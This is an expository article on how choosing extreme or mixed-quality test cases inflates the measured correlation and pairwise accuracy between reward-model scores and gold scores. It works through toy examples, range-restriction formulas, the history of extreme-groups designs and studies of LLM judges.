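# How selecting extreme cases inflates the apparent agreement between reward models and ground truth

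## Reward models and the figures used to validate them

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs, because asking people to rate every response would take too long and cost too much. Before relying on a reward model, they usually validate it on a test sample of responses. They obtain a trusted score, called the gold score, for each response and calculate how well the reward model's scores, called proxy scores, agree with the gold scores.

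Researchers treat a high agreement figure as evidence that a reward model can stand in for the gold score, but the figure also depends on the sample. The same reward model will agree with the gold score much more closely on a sample that mixes excellent and terrible responses than on one where the responses are close in quality.

### How a reward model arrives at a score

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the canonical reward model as a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled to show which response a person preferred. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. If the first response scores a and the second scores b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). This probability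 is 88% if the first response scores two points higher and 50% if the scores are equal.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Because both members of a pair answer the same prompt, training doesn't directly constrain how scores for different prompts compare. This affects any correlation that pools scores from many prompts.

Reward models for reasoning tasks include outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and process reward models, which score each step toward the answer.

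An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. When developers use its verdicts for selection or training, the judge serves as a reward model and needs the same validation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights.

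### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, many developers now use that program to set the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, advises making the task checkable if possible, because a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. It also concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

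Current systems therefore mix the two. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but adds that developers often document these practices only partly.

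Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no training. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often run related techniques. Rejection sampling, a widespread training method, fine-tunes the model on responses selected this way.

Ranking systems use the same scores to build leaderboards of language models. They collect responses from many models, have a judge or reward model compare them, and add up the results.

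### Where the gold scores come from

People are the obvious source of ground truth. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. For a second test set based on correctness, they sampled 32 responses per prompt from a single language model, on benchmarks where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. They dropped prompts where the responses were all right or all wrong, since no reward model could improve on a random pick there. They also dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

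A stronger model can also supply the gold scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. With as many gold scores as they liked, they found that the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued, a pattern that would have been too expensive to trace with human labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three stronger models as their gold label. In all these studies, "agreement with gold" means agreement with other models, which may have faults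 of their own.

### Three agreement figures on six responses

Suppose a language model has given six answers to one prompt. Experts have rated the answers from 0 to 10, and all six are usable. A reward model has also given them proxy scores on its own arbitrary scale.

| Response | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| E | 9 | 9 |
| F | 10 | 5 |

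The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gold scores average 7.5 and the proxy scores average 5. Each response has two deviations from these averages, and the products of these pairs add up to 12 across the six responses. The squared deviations add up to 17.5 for gold and 46 for the proxy. The correlation is therefore 12 / √(17.5 × 46) = 0.42.

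A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Spearman's version uses the difference between each response's ranks on the two scores. Here the differences are 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 18. For n responses, the correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1), which here gives 1 − 108/210 = 0.49.

Published values can be much lower. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports average Spearman correlations of 0.19 to 0.36 between small proxies and a gold reward model. Best-of-n sampling with those proxies still improved the responses up to a point, but larger samples then made them worse.

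Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the proxy and gold scores rank in the same order. Six responses form 15 pairs. The proxy misorders five of them (A–B, A–D, C–D, C–F and E–F), so its accuracy is 10/15, or 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kendall's rank correlation puts the same information on another scale by subtracting the share of misordered pairs from the share of correctly ordered ones, which gives 0.33 here.

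Conventions differ. Frick and colleagues leave out pairs that the voter called a tie. In most of *RewardBench 2*, a widely known test by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

Whether a reward model looks good or bad can depend on the figure chosen, especially when one figure compares individual responses and another compares whole language models. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the post that accompanied their paper, Frick, Li and colleagues list results on harder prompts. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with voters on 56.6% of response pairs, the lowest accuracy in the table and below the 59.8% of a naive baseline based on length. But when it ranked the 20 language models behind those responses, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, compared with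 0.34 for the baseline. Averaging over many comparisons cancels errors that have no consistent direction, so a reward model can be poor at judging single pairs and still rank language models well.

For training, accuracy on single pairs seems to matter more than agreement on model rankings. Frick and colleagues trained one language model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Pairwise accuracy predicted the outcome best, while the Spearman correlation on model rankings predicted almost nothing. The experiment was small, with nine reward models and one training method, but few others test reward models against human votes on the language models they were used to train.

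Less accurate judgments can still produce better training results. Zhang and colleagues replaced a judge's true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, this lowered the accuracy of the verdicts in all four settings they tested, yet training on the ratings gave better results in seven of eight comparisons. They attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties, which gives the training algorithm more differences to learn from.

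### Two bad responses join the set

Two failed responses now join the six. G breaks off after one sentence, and H answers a different question. The experts give G a 1 and H a 2. The reward model gives G a −2 and H a −4, so it correctly rates both as bad but reverses the experts' order.

| Agreement figure | Six responses | Eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.49 | 0.76 |
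| Pairwise accuracy | 67% | 79% |

The reward model is unchanged. It still misorders the same five pairs among the original six responses, and it also misorders the two failures, G and H. But it correctly orders all 12 pairs that match G or H with one of the six usable responses, which brings the total to 22 correct pairs out of 28. The Pearson correlation rises for a similar reason, since G and H contribute 53 of the 83 in the sum of the products of deviations. Best-of-n selection has not improved, because the reward model picks E over F, the best response, whether it chooses from six responses or eight.

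Both columns are correct, but which one applies depends on the target population, the responses that the reward model will have to tell apart in use. If a quarter of those responses are failures like G and H, the right-hand column applies. If the language model hardly ever fails so badly, the left-hand column applies, and a report of 0.82 would mislead anyone making a decision about the reward model. For any validation, we therefore need to know how much of the agreement figure comes from the reward model, how much comes from the choice of cases, and what the figure would be on the target population.

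Some researchers already guard against inflated correlations. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, compares success rates after training under different reward designs. For one pair of designs, these rates have a Pearson correlation of 0.916 over all 18 data points. The paper warns that pooling tasks and including shared baselines can strengthen such a correlation, and it bases its main comparison on seven models without those baselines.

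The sample matters for accuracy benchmarks too. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and average results in best-of-16 selection. The score was much less closely related to results in reinforcement learning, where they tried 17 reward models. Decent and good scorers led to similar results there, and high scorers often failed to help when they came from a different lineage than the language model in training, for example from a sibling that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gains from training in its experiments, and predicted them far less well than the other accuracy measures it compared.

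### Fields that met the problem earlier

Personnel psychologists encountered distorted correlations when they validated hiring tests on people the employer had already hired, few of whom had low scores. Educational testers had the same problem with admission tests, because only admitted students go on to earn grades. In both fields, selection usually made the correlation too low. Researchers who evaluate automatic metrics for machine translation also found the opposite effect, in which a few very poor translation systems raised a metric's correlation with human ratings.

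Little of this experience has reached the people who build reward models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool, developed by separate research communities. Both score the quality of generated text, and both need to agree with expert raters. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while papers on reward models cited their own field almost 40% of the time. Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods but remain separate, partly because a metric tends to lose its value as a measure once models are trained to optimize it.

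One of Gehrmann's examples has the same problem as the toy set. The multilingual benchmark RewardBench-M tests whether a model can tell which of two translations human raters scored higher, and it divides the pairs into easy and hard by the gap between the two human scores. Every model tested was close to perfect on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, GPT-4o, one of the best models, scored between 61% and 80%, depending on the language pair. Gehrmann then ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard pairs. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, but on English-to-Chinese it reached 86% against GPT-4o's 80%. The benchmark's baselines had not included any translation metric.

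## How the choice of cases raises or lowers a correlation

The toy set's correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.82 partly because the eight responses have a wider spread. A short formula, based on a relation Karl Pearson published in 1903, predicts how much of the rise comes from that spread.

### What selection leaves unchanged

Let X be the score used to choose the cases and Y the other score. X is the gold score if developers pick responses they know to be good or bad, and the proxy score if they pick responses the reward model rated very high or very low.

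The formula depends on two assumptions about the population. The first is that the relation is linear, so that Y = a + bX + E, where b is the slope and E is an error that averages zero at every value of X. The second is that E has the same variance at every value of X. Jackson and Ree (1990) prove the formula from these two assumptions alone in *Tool for Studying the Effects of Range Restriction in Correlation Coefficient Estimation*, so the scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. They wrote for the US Air Force, which can observe performance only in the people it has accepted.

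If we select cases only by their X values, the cases kept at any given X are a fair sample of all cases with that X. Their average Y is still a + bX, and they scatter around it as widely as before. A line fitted to the selected sample therefore has the same slope on average, whether we keep the top, the middle or both ends. If the proxy score rises by an average of half a point for each extra gold point in the population, it also does so in a sample of extremes chosen by gold score.

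Selection on X still changes the correlation. Jackson and Ree explain why by treating the correlation as a measure of how well X scores predict which of two randomly chosen people has the higher Y score. For responses, success at this prediction is pairwise accuracy. The prediction is easier when the slope is steep, the error is small, or the two X scores are far apart. Of these, selection on X changes only how far apart the X scores typically are.

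The algebra is simplest if both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population. The slope then equals the population correlation ρ, and the error variance is 1 − ρ². Let k be the standard deviation of X in the selected sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. In the selected sample, the variance of X is k², the covariance of X and Y is ρk², and the variance of Y is ρ²k² + 1 − ρ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation in the selected sample:

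r′ = ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²)

If k is 1, r′ equals ρ. A k above 1 (range enhancement) raises the correlation, and a k below 1 (range restriction) lowers it. If ρ is 0, r′ is 0 for every k, so selecting extreme cases doesn't create a relation where none exists. But if ρ is even slightly above 0, a large enough k brings r′ arbitrarily close to 1.

The covariance grows with k², so it is biased, unlike the slope. The encyclopedia entry *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) incorrectly lists both as unbiased.

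Selecting responses by gold score preserves only one of the two regression slopes. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and developers keep the top and bottom tenths of responses by gold score. The slope of the proxy score on the gold score remains 0.5. The slope of the gold score on the proxy score, which shows how much quality increases on average with each extra proxy point, rises from 0.5 to 1.04. Estimating this second slope accurately therefore requires choosing the cases by proxy score or at random.

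### One reward model in five samples

To calculate k for a particular selection, we need the distribution of X. Suppose it is normal. Let p be the share of the population kept in each tail, z the cut-off in standard deviations, and h the height of the standard normal curve at z. The average squared score above the cut-off is 1 + zh/p, and by symmetry it is the same in the lower tail. When a sample keeps both tails, its mean is 0, so this average is also its variance:

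k² = 1 + zh/p

When a sample keeps only the upper tail, its mean is h/p, and the variance is 1 + zh/p − (h/p)².

For the top and bottom quarters, p is 0.25, z is 0.674 and h is 0.318. The variance is 1 + 0.857 = 1.857, so k = √1.857 = 1.363. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation in the sample is 0.5 × 1.363 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 1.857) = 0.62. The same steps give the other values.

| | Top and bottom tenths | Outer quarters | Full range | Top half | Top tenth |
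|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1.80 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| r′ if ρ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| r′ if ρ = 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A single reward model with ρ = 0.5 can thus produce a correlation of 0.72 or 0.23 without any mistake in the calculation. The table also shows how selection can distort a comparison between two reward models. The weaker one reaches 0.49 on the top and bottom tenths, while the stronger one reaches 0.50 on a representative sample and only 0.33 on the top half. Readers can't use published correlations from different samples to rank reward models unless they know something about the spread of each sample.

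Pairwise accuracy moves in the same direction as the correlation. With ρ = 0.5 and normal scores, the reward model orders 67% of random pairs correctly in the full range, about 74% in the top and bottom tenths combined, and about 57% in the top tenth alone. In the combined sample, half of the pairs match a response from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth, and the reward model orders about 92% of these correctly. In the other half, both responses come from the same tenth and it orders about 57% correctly, which brings the average down to 74%.

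The formula works reasonably well on real scores. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses data from people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The two scores correlate at 0.66. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, k is 0.51, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41, close to the observed 0.43. The chapter then adds a minimum ACT score, which lowers the correlation to 0.25. The formula doesn't cover this case, because selection now depends on both scores.

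The formula fits the toy set less well. The standard deviation of the gold scores is 1.76 times as large for all eight responses as for the first six. Starting from a correlation of 0.42, the formula predicts 0.63, but the actual correlation is 0.82, so the wider spread explains only a little more than half of the rise. The rest comes from a change in slope, which should not occur under a linear relation. The proxy score rises by 0.69 points per gold point among the first six responses and by 1.15 among all eight. The line through the first six predicts proxy scores of about 0.5 for G and 1.2 for H, but the reward model gave them −2 and −4.

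Six points are too few to estimate a slope well, so the toy set can't show whether this bend is real or due to chance. The same comparison with several hundred responses would be informative. A reward model that gives obvious failures very low scores but hardly distinguishes among usable answers would produce this pattern, and adding failures would raise its correlation by more than the formula predicts.

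The effect of selecting on a third variable, such as the length of a response or the language model that wrote it, is harder to predict. Jackson and Ree note that a narrower sample chosen this way can even have a higher correlation than the population. The rule that restriction lowers the correlation holds when cases are selected on one of the two scores being compared.

### Why researchers choose extreme cases on purpose

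Psychologists have used samples of extreme cases for more than a century. In 1900, Alfred Binet compared the five children judged most intelligent in a class of 32 with the six judged least intelligent. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues begin their history of the method with this study in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (2005), and trace its use up to the leading psychology journals of their own time.

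Cost is the best reason for the design. Fowler (1992), in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, describes researchers using it when X is cheap to measure and Y is expensive. They measure X in a large group, keep the cases with the highest and lowest values, and measure Y only in those. Validating a reward model can work the same way. Scoring 10,000 responses with the reward model costs little, but having experts rate even 200 of them may cost a lot.

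The design also increases statistical power, the probability that a test detects a relation that exists. Widely spaced values of X give a more precise estimate of the slope than values crowded together. For samples of equal size, selecting extremes multiplies the quantity that determines the test's power by k = √(1 + zh/p), the same factor that inflates the correlation. The required sample size depends on the square of this quantity, so 100 responses from the top and bottom quarters are about as good for detecting a linear relation as 186 random ones, and 100 from the top and bottom tenths are about as good as 325.

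Preacher and colleagues confirmed the gain in power by simulation. They drew samples of 24 to 480 cases from populations with correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, using the full range, the outer thirds or the outer quarters, with 10,000 samples for each combination. They detected the correlation more often when selection was more extreme, especially in small samples. When the population correlation was zero, the share of significant results stayed near the nominal 5%, so the gain did not come from additional false positives.

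If the number of Y measurements is fixed and the supply of cases is unlimited, power keeps rising as the groups become more extreme. *The use of extreme groups to test for the presence of a relationship* (Feldt, 1961) considers a different situation, in which the researcher has already measured X in a fixed pool of people and then compares the average Y of the two ends. Smaller groups lie further apart, but their averages are less reliable. For a weak relation, power depends on h/√p, where p is the fraction of the pool in each group and h is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff. This ratio is highest, at 0.64, when each group holds about 27% of the pool, and it falls to 0.56 for groups of either 10% or 50%. Fowler gives the optimum as 27% for a correlation of 0.1 and 23% for a correlation of 0.8, so it hardly depends on the strength of the relation.

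Before Feldt's paper, educational testers were already using this "27 percent rule" to check whether strong students answer a test question correctly more often than weak ones.

Comparing two averages ignores the differences within each group. Alf and Abrahams (1975), in *The use of extreme groups in assessing relationships*, kept these differences by calculating a correlation from the individual scores in the two groups. They showed that this is more powerful than either Feldt's comparison or a correlation in a random sample of the same size. When the relation is weak and each group contains 27% of the cases, the gain over Feldt's comparison is about 8% according to the formulas.

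Analyzing individual scores also removes the reason for stopping at 27%. Every additional case from the pool adds some information about the slope, so it is best to measure the whole pool. The 27% rule is meant for comparing two averages. A team that correlates proxy and gold scores should include as many responses as its labeling budget allows.

Splitting scores into two classes lowers a correlation, unlike selecting extreme cases, which raises it. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) shows that splitting a normal variable at its median multiplies the correlation by 0.798. In the paper's example, the correlation in a sample of 50 fell from 0.30 to 0.21 after the split and was no longer significant.

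Studies often keep only extreme cases and also reduce quality to two labels, and the two effects partly cancel. Consider a reward model with ρ = 0.5 and responses labeled "good" or "bad". If the labels split the full range at the median, the correlation is 0.40. If they cover only the top and bottom quarters, it is 0.58. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell how far it is from the original 0.50.

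Real scores are often skewed, so Fowler tested the 27 percent rule on nine distributions, some lopsided and some with many outliers. The best group size was roughly the same for all of them except the uniform distribution, where it was smaller. But he also describes a study in which the cut-off changed the conclusion. In 1954, Kendall gave an anxiety questionnaire to 93 people and compared clinical ratings for the top and bottom 27 percent. The difference was not significant (p = 0.083), but the difference between the top and bottom 13 percent was (p = 0.001), even though that comparison used fewer than half as many people.

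Fowler suspects that the skewed questionnaire scores were responsible. That may be right, but trying a second cut-off after the first fails also raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers who use extreme groups in a validation should set the cut-offs before anyone sees the gold scores.

### Reading the inflated figure as a population value

The main objection to the design is to how researchers use the resulting coefficient. Preacher and colleagues measured the inflation in a second simulation. For each population correlation from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.02, they generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each. They compared the average correlation in the outer thirds and outer quarters with the average in full-range data. The inflation was zero at population correlations of 0 and 1 and positive in between.

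*A latent variable model approach to estimating systematic bias in the oversampling method* (Hauner, Zinbarg and Revelle, 2013) reports that the correlation in this simulation was inflated by between 0 and about 0.13. The selection formula gives nearly the same result. It raises the correlation by at most 0.07 for the outer thirds and 0.12 for the outer quarters, both at correlations slightly above 0.5.

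The simulation went no further than the top and bottom quarters, where the gain was 0.12. With the top and bottom tenths, the formula gives a gain of up to 0.22. Weak correlations increase most in relative terms, so selecting extreme cases most inflates the results for weak reward models, where an accurate figure matters most. In the outer quarters, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.39, an increase of almost a third, and for correlations near zero the increase approaches 36%. In the top and bottom tenths, it approaches 80%.

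Preacher and colleagues conclude that a correlation computed from extreme groups doesn't describe the population, and that researchers should not compare it with coefficients from other studies or include it in a meta-analysis. They recommend estimating the correlation from full-range data or reporting the slope in raw units. Researchers can also run the selection formula in reverse, but Preacher and colleagues had not seen a recent extreme-groups study that did so. Feldt warned in 1961 that the method was almost certain to be abused, because it lets an experimenter exaggerate trivial results. He wanted researchers to use it only to establish that a linear relation exists, not to measure its strength.

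Used in that way, the design is sound. It detects weak relations with fewer expensive measurements, doesn't change the false alarm rate, and gives an unbiased slope if the relation is linear. Preacher considers it best suited to pilot studies that look for promising trends in small samples. For example, a team that wants to know whether an LLM judge can assess legal writing in Finnish at all could reasonably ask experts to rate 40 answers from the two ends of the judge's scale. If the experts' ratings don't differ between the two groups, the team can skip a larger study.

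Developers who validate a reward model, however, usually want to know how strongly its scores relate to quality in the target population, because hardly anyone doubts that a model trained on a few hundred thousand human preferences has some relation to quality. A coefficient from extreme groups isn't enough on its own to estimate the strength of that relation.

Many studies of mental disorders compare patients with healthy controls screened so strictly that nobody with a past disorder, or even a tendency to worry, remains. These "supernormal" controls are as unusual as the patients. The two groups therefore differ more than patients and ordinary people do, and they differ in almost everything researchers measure, from mood to cognition and physiology. A validation set that contrasts polished expert answers with deliberately damaged ones would have the same fault, because both kinds of answer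 would be more extreme in quality than any the reward model will score in use.

Cases chosen for an extreme score may also be less extreme than they look. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people measured twice, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two measurements. Only 69% of those who scored in the top or bottom quarter the first time were in the same quarter the second time. With a correlation of 0.90, 76% were. If a single expert's rating decides which responses count as excellent, some will be included only because the expert happened to rate them generously, and a second rating would move them toward the middle. Preacher and colleagues also reject the common belief that extreme scores are more reliable than others.

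### What the missing middle could have shown

A sample of extremes can't show whether the relation between the scores is linear, yet both the formula and the stable slope depend on linearity. Preacher and colleagues mention that the scores could be strongly related at the two ends but have no stable relation in between. Someone who has only the two ends will fit a straight line through them and have no data from the middle to check it against.

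A hypothetical reward model shows how misleading it can be to select extreme cases. Suppose its scores average −2 for the worst tenth of responses, 0 for the middle 80%, and 2 for the best tenth, with random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Its scores correlate with the gold score at 0.87 when the top and bottom tenths are taken together, even though they are pure noise within the middle 80%.

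The correlation is 0.52 over the full range but 0.87 in the two outer tenths. A linear reward model with the same full-range correlation would reach only 0.74 in those tenths, so it would look worse despite being more useful. Reversing the selection formula doesn't recover the full-range correlation, since it would turn the 0.87 into an estimate of 0.70.

Such a reward model might work well as a filter against failures but would be useless for choosing among typical responses, and a plot of the full range would make this obvious. Feldt held that researchers should use extreme groups only when they have strong grounds for assuming linearity. Researchers rarely have such grounds for a new reward model until someone has examined the middle of the range.

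Collecting gold scores for the full range and then dropping the middle makes even less sense. Preacher and colleagues call this post hoc subgrouping and advise against it without reservation, because the money is already spent and removing cases can only reduce power. Under normality, the outer quarters hold 93% of the information about the slope, so dropping the middle half of the responses loses little precision. Dropping them also raises a correlation of 0.50 to 0.62, which makes the practice tempting, but it removes the responses that could have shown whether a straight line fit the data.

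## Deciding which comparisons the reward model must get right

A correlation is inflated only relative to a target population, so anyone planning a validation should first write down which responses the reward model will have to compare.

### Target populations for ranking, selection and training

When developers rank language models, many errors on single response pairs average out, as in the tests by Frick and colleagues. But averaging doesn't always help that much. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. The median judge ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of systems as the voters did, and the worst only about 21.

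How well a metric ranks systems also depends on how far apart the systems are. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by the word sequences it shares with a human-written one, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. In one of their two validation sets, the systems fell into clusters about 5 ROUGE points apart. But the papers they surveyed reported an average improvement of only 0.5 points over earlier systems. For systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE had almost no correlation with human judgments. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same doubt about LLM judges of search engines, since a high correlation over a whole leaderboard doesn't show that a judge can tell the best systems apart.

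Best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analyzed 5,000 prompts with four similar responses each, all from Llama models. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in gold scores. The remaining 19% lay within prompts, so the standard deviation among answers to one prompt was √0.19 = 0.44 times the overall one. A correlation that pools all the responses can be high because the judge gives higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers, which doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt.

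For reinforcement learning, the target population is the output of the policy, the language model being trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's prompts and responses differ much from those in training. The policy's outputs also change as it learns. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs is generally no longer the best fit after the first update, even with unlimited training data, unless it can match human preferences exactly.

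Training can also narrow the range of answer quality. Suppose it removes the worst answers and halves the standard deviation of the gold scores. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.28 under the selection formula, and pairwise accuracy falls from 67% to 59%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Validating a reward model for training should therefore cover outputs from several stages of a run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this for tasks with an answer key, checking all 25,600 responses that a small language model produced during each run. With the judge it proposes, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to produce a kind of answer the judge overrated.

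### Accuracy as a function of the gap

These target populations differ mainly in their gaps, where a gap is the difference in gold score between the two responses in a pair. The linear model from the previous section shows how accuracy depends on the gap. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ in the population, and the errors are normal and independent.

Take two responses whose gold scores differ by Δ. Their proxy scores differ by ρΔ on average. Each proxy score has an error variance of 1 − ρ², so the difference between them has a variance of 2(1 − ρ²). The reward model orders the pair correctly if it gives the better response the higher score, which happens with probability

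accuracy at gap Δ = Φ(ρΔ / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For ρ = 0.5 and a gap of one standard deviation, the fraction is 0.5 / √1.5 = 0.41, and the accuracy is 66%. If the gold scores are normal too, the accuracy over random pairs is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Population correlation | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Random pairs |
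|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 66% | 79% | 89% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 76% | 92% | 98% | 75% |

Changing only the mix of gaps in a test set can change a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose 80% of the pairs in one test set have a gap of 0.5 and 20% have a gap of 3, while a second test set has these shares reversed. A reward model with ρ = 0.5 is 64% accurate on the first set and 83% accurate on the second. The mix can even hide a large difference in quality. A weak reward model with ρ = 0.3 is 71% accurate on the second set, about the same as the 70% that a much better one with ρ = 0.7 gets on the first.

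Real judges show the same pattern. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses directly, its accuracy rose from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) divided pairs of speech recordings into equal-sized bins by the difference in their human quality ratings. Even the best reward model misordered at least 40% of the closest pairs, and error rates fell markedly as the difference grew.

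Landesberg also changed the mix directly by including a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt. GPT-5 scored each response separately. Leaving out ties, its scores put 67.6% of the pairs among the four similar responses in the right order. With the fifth response included, the figure rose to 88.2%, because GPT-5 ordered 98.2% of the new pairs correctly. The fifth response added only four pairs per prompt to the six formed by the similar responses. But GPT-5 gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the similar pairs, so about two-thirds of the pairs that counted were easy ones that included the unhelpful response.

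### The case against judging by close pairs

If gold scores are normally distributed, 52% of random pairs have a gap below one standard deviation and only 16% have a gap above two. A reward model with ρ = 0.5 makes about 66% of its errors on pairs with gaps below one standard deviation and about 7% on pairs with gaps above two. The overall error rate therefore mostly measures performance on close pairs.

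Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that this makes it a poor guide to how well an LLM judge can rank texts. They fit the ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here gives each text a strength instead of a reward score. If two strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text should win only 52.5% of the time, so a wrong verdict is almost as likely as a correct one and hardly affects the fitted ranking. If they differ by 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict is strong evidence against the correct order. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference in strength. Random reversals on close pairs also average out over many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs tend to push a text's estimated strength in one direction.

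They illustrate this with simulated judges that each agree with simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differ only in which pairs they get wrong. The more a judge's errors fall on distant pairs, the less its final ranking resembles the true one. At higher levels of agreement the differences between judges shrink, because they all rank the texts well.

Brocai and Becker then tested six fairly small language models as judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and on 200 student essays. Each judge saw every pair twice, in both orders, and was consistent on a pair if it gave the same verdict both times. Testing six judges on two sets of texts produced 12 results in which to compare measures of consistency with the accuracy of the final ranking.

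| Measure | Spearman correlation with ranking accuracy | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Consistency on the closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Consistency on the most distant quarter | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Preference for the first text when inconsistent | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Share of contradictory triples of verdicts | −0.61 | 0.17 |

Only consistency on distant pairs clearly correlated with ranking accuracy. On the readability texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both presentation orders for 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69).

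Twelve results from six judges are too few to dismiss the other measures, and the correlations of 0.56 and −0.61 may well reflect real relations. The experiment also measured whether judges agree with themselves, not whether they agree with people on single pairs. For pairwise agreement with people, the case rests on the Bradley-Terry argument and the simulation, which both support it if the aim is to rank items of widely varying quality from many comparisons.

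### When close pairs decide the outcome

When best-of-n selection chooses among similar answers, few pairs differ widely in quality. In Landesberg's data, one standard deviation among answers to the same prompt equals only 0.44 standard deviations on the overall scale. If the linear model also holds within prompts, a reward model with ρ = 0.5 orders a pair separated by this gap correctly 57% of the time. Accuracy on a test set of mostly larger gaps is weak evidence of how well the reward model chooses among similar answers.

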